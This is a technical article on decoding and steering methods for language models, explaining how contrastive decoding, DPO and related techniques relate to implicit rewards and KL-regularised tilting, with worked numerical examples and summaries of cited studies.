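# Decoding and Steering Methods as Implicit Rewards for Controlling Language Models

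## How decoding, steering and rewards fit together

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers usually change what a model produces by training it further, which adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Decoding and steering methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. Decoding methods change how the program picks words from the probabilities, while steering methods change the intermediate numbers from which the model computes those probabilities. Both need little computation compared with training, and an operator can switch them on for one answer and off for the next.

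The standard way to train a model to behave well uses a reward, a number that rates each answer. Developers usually get this number from a second model, which they fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. Decoding and steering often use no reward. In theory, though, reward training aims for a change in the model's probabilities that closely resembles the change a decoding method makes, and researchers disagree about what this similarity implies.

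### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: raise $e$ to the power of each logit, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. With $s(v)$ for the logit of token $v$,

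$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)}}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "Paris", "a" and "located", with logits 5, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

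Adding a number $c$ to a token's logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^c$ before the softmax divides by the total. Adding 2 to the logit of "a" gives it the same probability as "Paris", about 49% each. Much of decoding research concerns what to add to the logits.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, write it as

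$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Where one can intervene

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of controlling a running model into prompting, manipulating its internal state, and decoding. It helps to split decoding in two, giving four places to intervene, because changing the odds of the next token is a different operation from choosing among complete answers.

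Prompting is the easiest way to control a model. An operator writes "be polite" above the user's question, and this shifts the model's probabilities for every later token. But small changes in wording can change the results substantially.

The next place to intervene is the logits. Temperature, the setting most users know, divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by a number below one makes likely tokens even likelier, while a number above one evens out the probabilities. Many commercial interfaces also let users forbid particular tokens or give them a fixed bonus or penalty. Welleck and colleagues note that providers increasingly withhold the full next-token probabilities, partly for security, so outsiders often have to rely on such settings.

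Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way from text to logits. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations during generation to make some trait more likely in the output. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), early work took this direction from the difference in activations between opposing prompts, and later work averaged such differences over many examples to make the direction more stable.

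Finally, best-of-$N$ sampling chooses among complete answers. The program draws $N$ answers independently, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes more computing time because the model has to produce $N$ answers for every one the user sees.

### Control with a score and without one

Take a shop that runs a chatbot and would like it to be warmer with customers. One way to get there is to run the model twice at every token, once with the instruction "reply warmly" and once with "reply curtly", and to favour the tokens that the warm instruction makes likelier. Writing $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the two sets of logits, Wang and colleagues give the general form of this technique, contrastive decoding, as

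$$\text{softmax}\big(z^+ + \gamma\,(z^+ - z^-)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. If "Sorry" has probability 0.20 under the warm instruction and 0.05 under the curt one, its log-ratio (the log of one probability minus the log of the other) is $\log 4$, and at $\gamma = 1$ its weight goes up fourfold before the program rescales everything to add up to one. Nobody has rated an answer or trained a scorer. This is reward-free control.

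The shop could instead buy a program that rates text for politeness and let the rating adjust the odds of each token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the usual rule as

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{\le t}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, meaning the unmodified language model, $r$ is the score of the text including the candidate token, and $w$ is a weight. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so reward-augmented decoding, a form of reward-shaped control that Welleck and colleagues describe, scores only the few most likely tokens.

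Both rules add a number to a token's log-probability and then rescale. In the politeness case, the number comes from a source that somebody chose or trained, while in the two-prompt case it comes from a subtraction.

### What reward training aims at

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, when a language model is trained on reward alone, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Even a perfect reward would not prevent this. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have observed in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

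The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new distribution $\pi$ over answers to a given prompt,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In words, it is the log-ratio of the two models, averaged over the answers that the new one gives. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised objective is then the expected reward minus a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence:

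$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty. The learned reward is accurate only for answers like those people compared, and a model that drifts far from its starting point produces answers unlike them.

The best possible $\pi$ has a closed form, and the derivation (which Rafailov and colleagues set out in full) takes a few lines. Bring both terms under one sum:

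$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its total and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

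The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the exponential tilt of the reference model, which multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e$ to the power of the reward over $\beta$, then rescales. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference model nearly unchanged, while a $\beta$ close to zero brings back the collapse onto top-scoring answers. The tilt cannot produce an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

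### Three answers to one customer

A customer wants to return shoes without a receipt, and the chatbot has three possible replies, with made-up probabilities and rewards.

| | Refuses curtly | Refuses politely | Refuses politely, offers store credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability times $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.600 | 0.815 | 0.739 |
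| Tilted probability, $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Tilted probability, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

At $\beta = 1$ the weights in the third row add up to $Z = 2.154$, and dividing them by $Z$ gives the fourth row. Expected reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, the KL divergence is 0.30, and the objective is 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged model. Always offering store credit would earn the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 2.30 would reduce the objective to −0.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

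Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies every weight by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148. Their total grows by that factor too, so the division cancels it and the tilted probabilities don't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards have the same optimum if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. We can't infer this amount from people's choices between pairs of answers either, because in the standard model of those choices only the difference between the two rewards matters. A reward of this kind ranks and spaces the answers to one prompt, but its absolute level carries no information, so a score of 7 on one question and 3 on another doesn't mean the first answer is better.

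The calculation also runs backwards. Rearranging the formula for the tilt gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The log-ratios between the first and fourth rows of the table are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the original rewards minus a constant, so they are still 1 apart. We cannot tell from these two rows alone whether the designer used the original rewards with $\beta = 1$ or rewards twice as large with $\beta = 2$, since both produce the same tilt.

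### How closely practice follows the formula

Developers can train the model towards the target tilt with reinforcement learning, or they can leave the model unchanged and use only its samples and their reward scores, which is how *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) frames reward-guided control at run time. Token-by-token rules are more approximate. Chittepu and colleagues stress that the formula is exact for complete answers but only a heuristic when applied to each next token, because a token's exact probability depends on everything that might follow it.

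Best-of-N comes close to the best tilt. With four draws from the chatbot above, it returns the curt refusal only if all four draws are curt, which has probability $0.6^4$, or 0.13. The polite refusal has probability 0.53 and the store credit 0.34. The expected reward is 1.21 at a divergence of 0.52, compared with about 1.26 for the best tilt at the same divergence. For long answers, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves, under some assumptions about the model and the reward, that the per-token gap between the best-of-N and tilted distributions goes to zero as the answers get longer and $N$ grows with them.

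In practice, reinforcement learning seems to do worse. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the most reward any method could gain at each level of KL divergence, then compares real methods with that limit. The experiments used a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model that should respond safely to harmful requests. Best-of-N, with $N$ up to 10,000, stayed on or near the limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well below it even after an extensive search for good settings. Two tasks on small models are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Still, the tilted reference model is the optimum of the training objective, and a trained model may be some distance from it.

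### The question that divides researchers

Any distribution over answers is the exponential tilt of the reference model for some reward, provided the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. Substituting $r(y) = \beta \log\,(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ into the formula cancels the reference probabilities and leaves $\pi$. Best-of-four on the shoe question therefore has an implicit reward, which differs from the reward used for scoring. At $\beta = 1$, the gaps between neighbouring replies are 2.09 and 0.67 under the implicit reward, while the scorer's gaps were both 1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that changing the temperature of the reference model, over whole answers, is equivalent to adding a multiple of that model's own log-probability to the reward.

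So if reward training only tilts the reference model, is every decoding rule that tilts it a reward method in disguise?

One view is that the log-ratio is the reward, even if no one explicitly defined it as one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the contrast term in contrastive decoding with an implicit reward, up to a scaling factor. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proves a similar result for a rule that contrasts the model's predictions with and without its written reasoning.

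Another answer, which draws on Korbak and colleagues, is that tilting is conditioning, meaning updating probabilities on evidence, and that a reward is just one way to express the evidence. The same formula can support both readings. *Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies models that handle images, interprets one log-ratio both as an implicit reward and as a measure of how much seeing the image changes the odds of a word.

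The remaining, practical answer is that good control needs an explicit reward, or a value function that predicts the reward of unfinished text, whatever one calls the log-ratio. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) train a reward model to score each next token, arguing that a scorer trained only on complete answers misjudges partial ones.

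## The view that every reweighting implies a reward

Anyone who can calculate the output probabilities of a decoding rule can also calculate a reward for which that output is ideal. For an output distribution $\pi$, it is the scaled log-ratio $\beta \log\,(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from the previous section. The total $Z$ is then 1, and the KL-regularised objective for any candidate distribution $q$ reduces to

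$$J(q) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

This is zero when $q$ equals $\pi$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi$ is the only optimum. The result is exact and also covers rules that forbid some answers, because we can give those answers a reward of minus infinity.

This argument applies whether $\pi$ came from reinforcement learning, a steering vector, or a subtraction between two prompts. People who hold this view conclude that training and decoding change a model in the same way by different means, and that we can study a decoding rule by working out which answers it rewards.

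### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for the tilt to earlier work. They added a way to train with it, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is the main reason the identity matters in practice.

The usual model of people's choices between answers, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Recovering a reward from a tilted model normally requires $\log Z$, and nobody can compute that for a real language model because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But $\log Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the difference:

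$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

Every term on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the model $\pi_\theta$ so that this formula gives high probability to the choices people made. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

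Suppose training doubles the chatbot's probability of refusing politely and halves its probability of refusing curtly. At $\beta = 1$, the two implicit rewards then differ by $\log 4$, so the predicted probability that people will choose the polite refusal is 80%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the same change gives only 53%, so training has to change the probabilities much more to express a strong preference. Pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly have the most influence on the model's weights during training. Without this weighting of pairs, training can make the model degenerate.

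Rafailov and colleagues also prove that restricting rewards to log-ratios loses nothing. Under mild assumptions, every reward has the same optimum as some log-ratio.

The DPO paper tested models of up to six billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. One task was to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO earned more of that reward than PPO at each level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The more relevant result for this section is that a log-ratio can be fitted to people's preferences using only their choices.

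### What a single token contributes

The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, which raises the question of what each token's share means. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, answer it with a value function. Let $V(s)$ be the value of an unfinished text $s$, defined as $\beta$ times the log of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's possible completions. This kind of average gives extra weight to the best completions. For the optimal model $\pi^*$ and a next token $v$,

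$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} = r(s, v) + V(s\,v) - V(s),$$

where $r(s,v)$ is any reward for the token itself. If people rate only complete answers, that term is zero until the last token, and up to then the log-ratio is simply the change in value. In reinforcement learning this quantity is an advantage, a measure of how much a particular choice improves the prospects.

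The shoe example shows how the shares add up. Suppose the curt refusal begins with "No", both polite replies begin with "Sorry", and $\beta = 1$. The value is $\log 2.154$, or 0.77, before any token, 1.36 after "Sorry", and 0 after "No". So the log-ratio is 0.59 for "Sorry" and −0.77 for "No". Continuing from "Sorry" to the offer of store credit, which has a reward of 2, adds 0.64. The two steps sum to 1.23, which is that reply's log-ratio in the original table.

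Token rewards are less certain than rewards for whole answers, because we could add a bonus for reaching some unfinished text and subtract it at the next token without changing the optimal model. The 0.59 might therefore be a reward for apologising, or it might reflect only the chance of store credit later, and we cannot determine which from the model's probabilities.

The sign of an implicit reward is also a poor guide to quality. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers is $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever training has changed the model's distribution over answers. Developers often start DPO from a model they have just fine-tuned on the preferred answers. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the implicit reward of those answers should then fall during training, a drop that practitioners had noticed and found somewhat puzzling.

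Their evidence that the token shares are meaningful is suggestive but limited. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries with DPO, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, an inflated salary and a management title. The token log-ratios changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. This is a single showcase example, with a few more in an appendix. They also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most promising partial summaries at each step and, for a DPO model, is equivalent to searching for high reward. Keeping five improved win rates by 10–15% over following a single path, but wider searches produced very long summaries and did worse.

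### Rules that subtract one model from another

Contrastive decoding is older than DPO and had no connection with preferences. As *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) defines it, the method uses two models, an "expert" and an "amateur", and scores each candidate token by

$$\log p_{\text{exp}}(v) - \log p_{\text{ama}}(v).$$

The amateur is usually a smaller model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical pair.

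On its own, this score would be a disaster. A nonsensical token with probability 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the amateur has a ratio of 100, and it would beat a sensible token with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The method therefore considers only tokens that pass a plausibility cut-off,

$$p_{\text{exp}}(v) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{exp}}(w).$$

When $\alpha = 0.1$ and the most likely token has probability 0.5, tokens with probability below 0.05 are excluded, so their implied reward is minus infinity.

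Several later methods add a difference of this kind to another model's log-probabilities. DExperts, as Wang and colleagues describe it, steers text away from toxic language or towards a chosen sentiment with an expert and an "anti-expert", a model of the unwanted kind of text. Proxy-tuning applies the difference between a small model before and after tuning to a large, untuned model. Emulated fine-tuning does the same and explicitly treats the difference as a reward. Decoding-time realignment uses a single model before and after preference training, and varies how much of the difference to apply.

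The table gives each rule for one token, before rescaling, and the reward at $\beta = 1$. Because these methods rescale at every token, the reward of a whole answer also includes a correction, which the table leaves out.

| Method | Next-token rule | Distributions contrasted | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Highest $\log (p_{\text{exp}}/p_{\text{ama}})$ among plausible tokens | Large model and small model | $\log (p_{\text{exp}}/p_{\text{ama}})$ |
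| DExperts | $p_{\text{base}}\,(p_{\text{exp}}/p_{\text{anti}})^{\gamma}$ | Model of wanted text and model of unwanted text | $\gamma \log (p_{\text{exp}}/p_{\text{anti}})$ |
| Proxy-tuning | $p_{\text{large}}\,(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{small}})^{\gamma}$ | Small model after and before tuning | $\gamma \log (p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{small}})$ |
| Emulated fine-tuning | $p_{\text{large}}\,(p_{\text{aligned}}/p_{\text{small}})^{\gamma}$ | Small model after and before preference training | $\gamma \log (p_{\text{aligned}}/p_{\text{small}})$ |
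| Decoding-time realignment | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{aligned}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\gamma}$ | Same model after and before preference training | $\gamma \log (\pi_{\text{aligned}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |

Context steering, which contrasts one model with and without a piece of context, has the same form.

The reward reading is useful for decoding-time realignment. If preference training at some $\beta$ has reached its optimum, the log-ratio is the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant. Multiplying the log-ratio by $\gamma$ should then give the model that training at $\beta/\gamma$ would have produced. The shoe example confirms this for whole answers, since doubling the log-ratios of the $\beta = 1$ row gives exactly the $\beta = 0.5$ row. A developer can therefore try different penalties without retraining.

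The token-level analysis of Rafailov and colleagues implies that proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning use the small model's advantages to guide the large model. This connects the two techniques to methods that train a separate value function to guide decoding. In principle, the small model's advantages are an imperfect fit for the large model, because the value of an unfinished answer depends on how the model is likely to continue it, and the large model may continue it differently.

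The entry for contrastive decoding depends on the reference model. Suppose we sample from the scores instead of taking the highest. If the reference is a uniform distribution over the plausible tokens, the implied reward is the whole log-ratio. If the reference is the expert, the reward is only $-\log p_{\text{ama}}$, which penalizes tokens the amateur considers likely, because the reference already includes the expert's probabilities.

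### Whether contrastive decoding raises the implied reward

This detail matters for *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which applies contrastive decoding to a model before and after DPO. With $c$ between 0 and 1 for the strength of the contrast, its rule scores each token by

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(v) - c \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v).$$

At $c = 0$ this rule is ordinary decoding from the trained model, and at $c = 1$ it uses only the log-ratio. The paper offers a proof that sampling with this rule gives higher expected implicit reward than sampling from the trained model. The proof drops an exponent, so it treats the rule as adding $c$ times the log-ratio to $\log \pi_{\text{after}}$, when the rule only subtracts $c \log \pi_{\text{before}}$.

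The claim can fail as a result. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 before training and 0.7 and 0.3 after. The expected log-ratio is 0.02 under the trained model. Sampling from the rule at $c = 1$ gives probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.39, which lowers the expected log-ratio to −0.02.

The experiments, however, took the highest-scoring token at every step instead of sampling, and for that procedure the claim holds for each individual token. Raising $c$ can only move the choice to a token that is less likely under $\pi_{\text{before}}$. Because the new token now scores at least as high as the old one, the loss in $\log \pi_{\text{after}}$ is at most $c$ times the loss in $\log \pi_{\text{before}}$, so the log-ratio cannot fall. This guarantee does not extend to whole answers, since changing an early token can change every later choice. Still, in two models with three billion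 parameters each, the implicit reward of whole answers rose steadily with $c$. The score from an explicit reward model was high for $c$ between 0.5 and 1 and dropped sharply below 0.5.

The main experiment used these small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, to produce training answers for larger ones. A GPT-4 judge compared the larger models' output with a fixed baseline's on two sets of instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table shows average scores that combine raw win rates with win rates adjusted for length or style.

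| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary answers from the small DPO model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive answers from the same small model | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The middle two rows are the most informative comparison, because the same small model produced both sets of answers. The scores were lower when GPT-5 was the judge, but the order of these rows did not change.

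The paper presents its method as working without an explicit reward, but the small models learned their preferences through DPO on pairs that an explicit reward model had ranked. The useful information about quality in the log-ratio therefore came from a conventional reward model.

### Alignment-aware decoding

Even a perfectly trained model will sometimes favour the worse of two answers. In the shoe example at $\beta = 1$, the polite refusal is still the most likely reply after tilting, with probability 0.38, although store credit has a higher reward. Store credit was rare under the reference model, and the tilt only partly corrects for that. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) proposes choosing tokens by the log-ratio alone, comparing a DPO model with the model from which its training started. The method applies the plausibility cut-off to the DPO model's probabilities,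 with $\alpha = 0.1$, and picks the remaining token with the highest log-ratio. In the shoe example, it would choose "Sorry" and then store credit. The cut-off serves the same protective purpose as the KL penalty in training.

They tested this on six preference datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the DPO models on a tenth of the preference data. They evaluated four of the datasets with a reward model trained on all of the data, and the other two with outside reward models. They compared the method with greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token) before and after DPO, best-of-two with a reward model, and a form of emulated fine-tuning that multiplies the same log-ratio by four and keeps the reference probabilities.

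Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. It beat greedy decoding from the DPO model in 60–99% of comparisons and beat emulated fine-tuning in 52–89%. Scoring with a reward model slightly favours a method designed to increase reward, so the other evaluations matter. With GPT-4 as judge, the method won 71.5% and 75.2% of comparisons with greedy decoding on two public DPO models, but only 44% on the smallest Qwen model trained on one dataset. Forty people made 502 judgements of answers from a three-billion-parameter model and preferred the method to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time. If the judgements were spread evenly over the four alternatives, 58.7% is about two standard errors above 50%, so the human evidence on this comparison is encouraging but not strong.

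The gains also depend on how many weights training adjusts. The main experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights. When DPO adjusted all the model's weights, the method had the highest average reward in 8 of 12 combinations. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that full training puts more of the preferences into the model and leaves less for decoding to recover.

### The objection that every distribution has a reward

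If a programming mistake makes a chatbot break off half its replies in mid-sentence, its output is still the exact optimum for a reward that favours unfinished sentences. Rafailov and colleagues accept that any language model's logits are optimal for some token-level reward, though that reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Because this is true of every output distribution, it cannot help us tell a good one from a bad one, and it is no evidence that anybody intended the result. The same output also has a different implied reward for each choice of reference model, as contrastive decoding showed.

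I think this objection succeeds against the bare identity.

 

Defenders can accept this whole objection, because DPO doesn't rely merely on an implicit reward existing. It fits that reward to people's choices, which could have contradicted it. On this reply, calling a log-ratio a reward is informative only if the log-ratio does more than describe the distribution it came from. For example, it might predict people's choices between new answers, work when transferred to another model, or correctly rank answers from other sources.

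There is some evidence for each. On prediction, Rafailov and colleagues point to RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models on which DPO models do well at classifying answers to reasoning problems. On transfer, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also used its small Llama model to produce training answers for the larger Qwen model, and the average score rose from 35.2 to 51.7, nearly as much as with a small model from the same family.

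*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence on ranking. It uses a DPO model's log-ratios to score unfinished answers, drops those with low scores, and continues each of the rest in several ways. In their tests, an ordinary reward model's scores for partial answers correlated only weakly with its scores for the finished ones. When the method used a weighted sum of token log-ratios instead, it beat best-of-N in about 60% of comparisons on most datasets and 65% on a set of tutoring questions, with the same amount of computation. It still won 55% with 6.3% of the computation.

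The failures are just as useful, because they show that the claim can be tested. Berdoz and colleagues replaced the matching reference model with generic Llama models of one and three billion parameters, which turned their method into ordinary contrastive decoding. On the Skywork dataset, the average reward fell from 19.27 to 13.08 and 10.88, both below the 13.64 from greedy decoding. The log-ratio also did little when DPO was trained on only 1% of the preference data. The method then won 51.1% of comparisons with best-of-two, compared with 74.6% when DPO was trained on all the data.

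Results on models trained with PPO were mixed, which is harder to reconcile with the view. In theory, the log-ratio of a PPO model is also an implicit reward, provided training came close to its optimum. Perhaps training often doesn't get that close, which would fit the shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured.

Nearly all the favourable results come from comparing a model before and after preference training, where people's choices or a reward model's rankings shaped the difference. A contrast between a large and a small model, or between a warm prompt and a curt one, also implies a reward, but these experiments give little reason to expect that reward to correspond to quality.

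## The view that reweighting is conditioning, with no reward needed

By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio of a text's probabilities under a warm prompt and a curt one measures how much the text raises the odds that the warm prompt came before it, even if the ratio doesn't track quality. People who start from this fact see reweighting as conditioning and don't need a reward to explain it. Some of them think reward training is itself a kind of conditioning.

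### Reward training as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues point out that the exponential tilt has the same form. The reference model supplies the prior over answers, $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and the optimum of KL-regularised training is the posterior.

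A probability can't exceed one, so we lower all the rewards by the same amount until the highest is zero, which leaves the tilt unchanged. The shoe rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, they correspond to an inspector who passes 13.5% of curt refusals, 36.8% of polite ones and every offer of store credit. Suppose the chatbot drafts replies until one passes. About 29% of its drafts pass, and of those, 28% are curt, 38% are polite and 34% offer store credit. These are the tilted probabilities from the original table. Halving $\beta$ squares each pass rate, as if a second inspector with the same pass rates also had to approve the draft.

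On this account, a developer should first specify a target distribution and then choose how to approximate it. Some targets need no graded reward. A ban on swear words gives probability zero to any text that contains one and keeps the relative odds of all other texts the same. If the shop bans curt refusals, the other two replies get 75% and 25%, the same three-to-one odds as before, and there is no $\beta$ to choose.

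When the output is bad, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor. A developer could in principle check the target before training by sampling from it slowly, drafting outputs and rejecting some of them.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework, because training on reward alone degenerates, whereas generative distributional control (GDC), a method from 2021, gets results comparable to KL-regularised training without being reinforcement learning. GDC minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over answers drawn from the target $\pi^*$. KL-regularised training minimises the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, so it averages over the model's own answers, as any expected-reward objective must. Korbak and colleagues conclude that these methods succeed because they match a distribution, and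 that "reward maximisation" only redescribes this. The argument shows that one can do without the reinforcement-learning objective, but someone still has to decide which answers the target favours.

They also admit that their Bayesian account is preliminary and doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as other researchers had found. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt raises expected reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. This is only a partial explanation because it covers just the optima for different values of $\beta$, and training at one value need not pass through the optima for other values.

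### Whether a model should settle on one best answer

In online discussion of the paper, critics argued that a language model should give the answer that looks best, just as a program that looks for the shortest path through a maze should return the shortest path. Spreading probability over the ten shortest paths would make the program worse. If we want ten different answers, they argued, we should reward variety directly, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier ones failed. They saw staying close to ordinary web text as a stopgap that keeps the model exploring during training and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

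Defenders reply that nobody has a perfect reward. Web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values, so a reward that only adjusts the distribution of that text is easier to get right than one that has to score arbitrary text. Korbak and colleagues add that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where the user wants a single output. It lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and the most likely output is often worse than one chosen using many samples.

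The reply holds only if staying close to the reference model is safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that it may not be. They argue that when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted agent's behaviour, a KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent trained on a flawed reward.

Models that search the web or hold long conversations raise a further difficulty, because they act in several steps and we may want them to choose well at each one. Defenders largely concede this. For a decision-maker, collapse onto the best action is arguably the goal and closeness to the original model is useful only as a means, though closeness might be worth having in itself for a model meant to store human knowledge. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the model is for, and the mathematics doesn't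 settle it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for an agent's whole course of action, and notes that researchers who treat control as inference already knew it.

Critics also doubted that the KL penalty matters much in practice, since PPO limits how far each update can move the model and may work without a separate penalty. Defenders answer that this limit is an implicit KL penalty, so training still updates a prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which endorses the Bayesian reading, agrees that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance. It reports that explicit penalties yield more proxy reward at a given distance but no more true reward. The Bayesian account is compatible with all of this, so it gives developers little help in choosing a training method.

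### Context Steering

Training-free methods make the case for conditioning more directly, because no reward enters at any stage. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, start from a user who writes "I am a toddler" and then asks for an explanation of Newton's second law. At every token, their method runs the model once with the first sentence and once without it. If $z_C$ and $z_\varnothing$ are the two sets of logits, the new logits are

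$$(1+\lambda)\, z_C - \lambda\, z_\varnothing.$$

Rearranging them gives $z_\varnothing + (1+\lambda)(z_C - z_\varnothing)$. The strength $\gamma$, measured from the model without the context, is therefore $1+\lambda$. The context has no effect at $\lambda = -1$, and $\lambda = 0$ is ordinary prompting.

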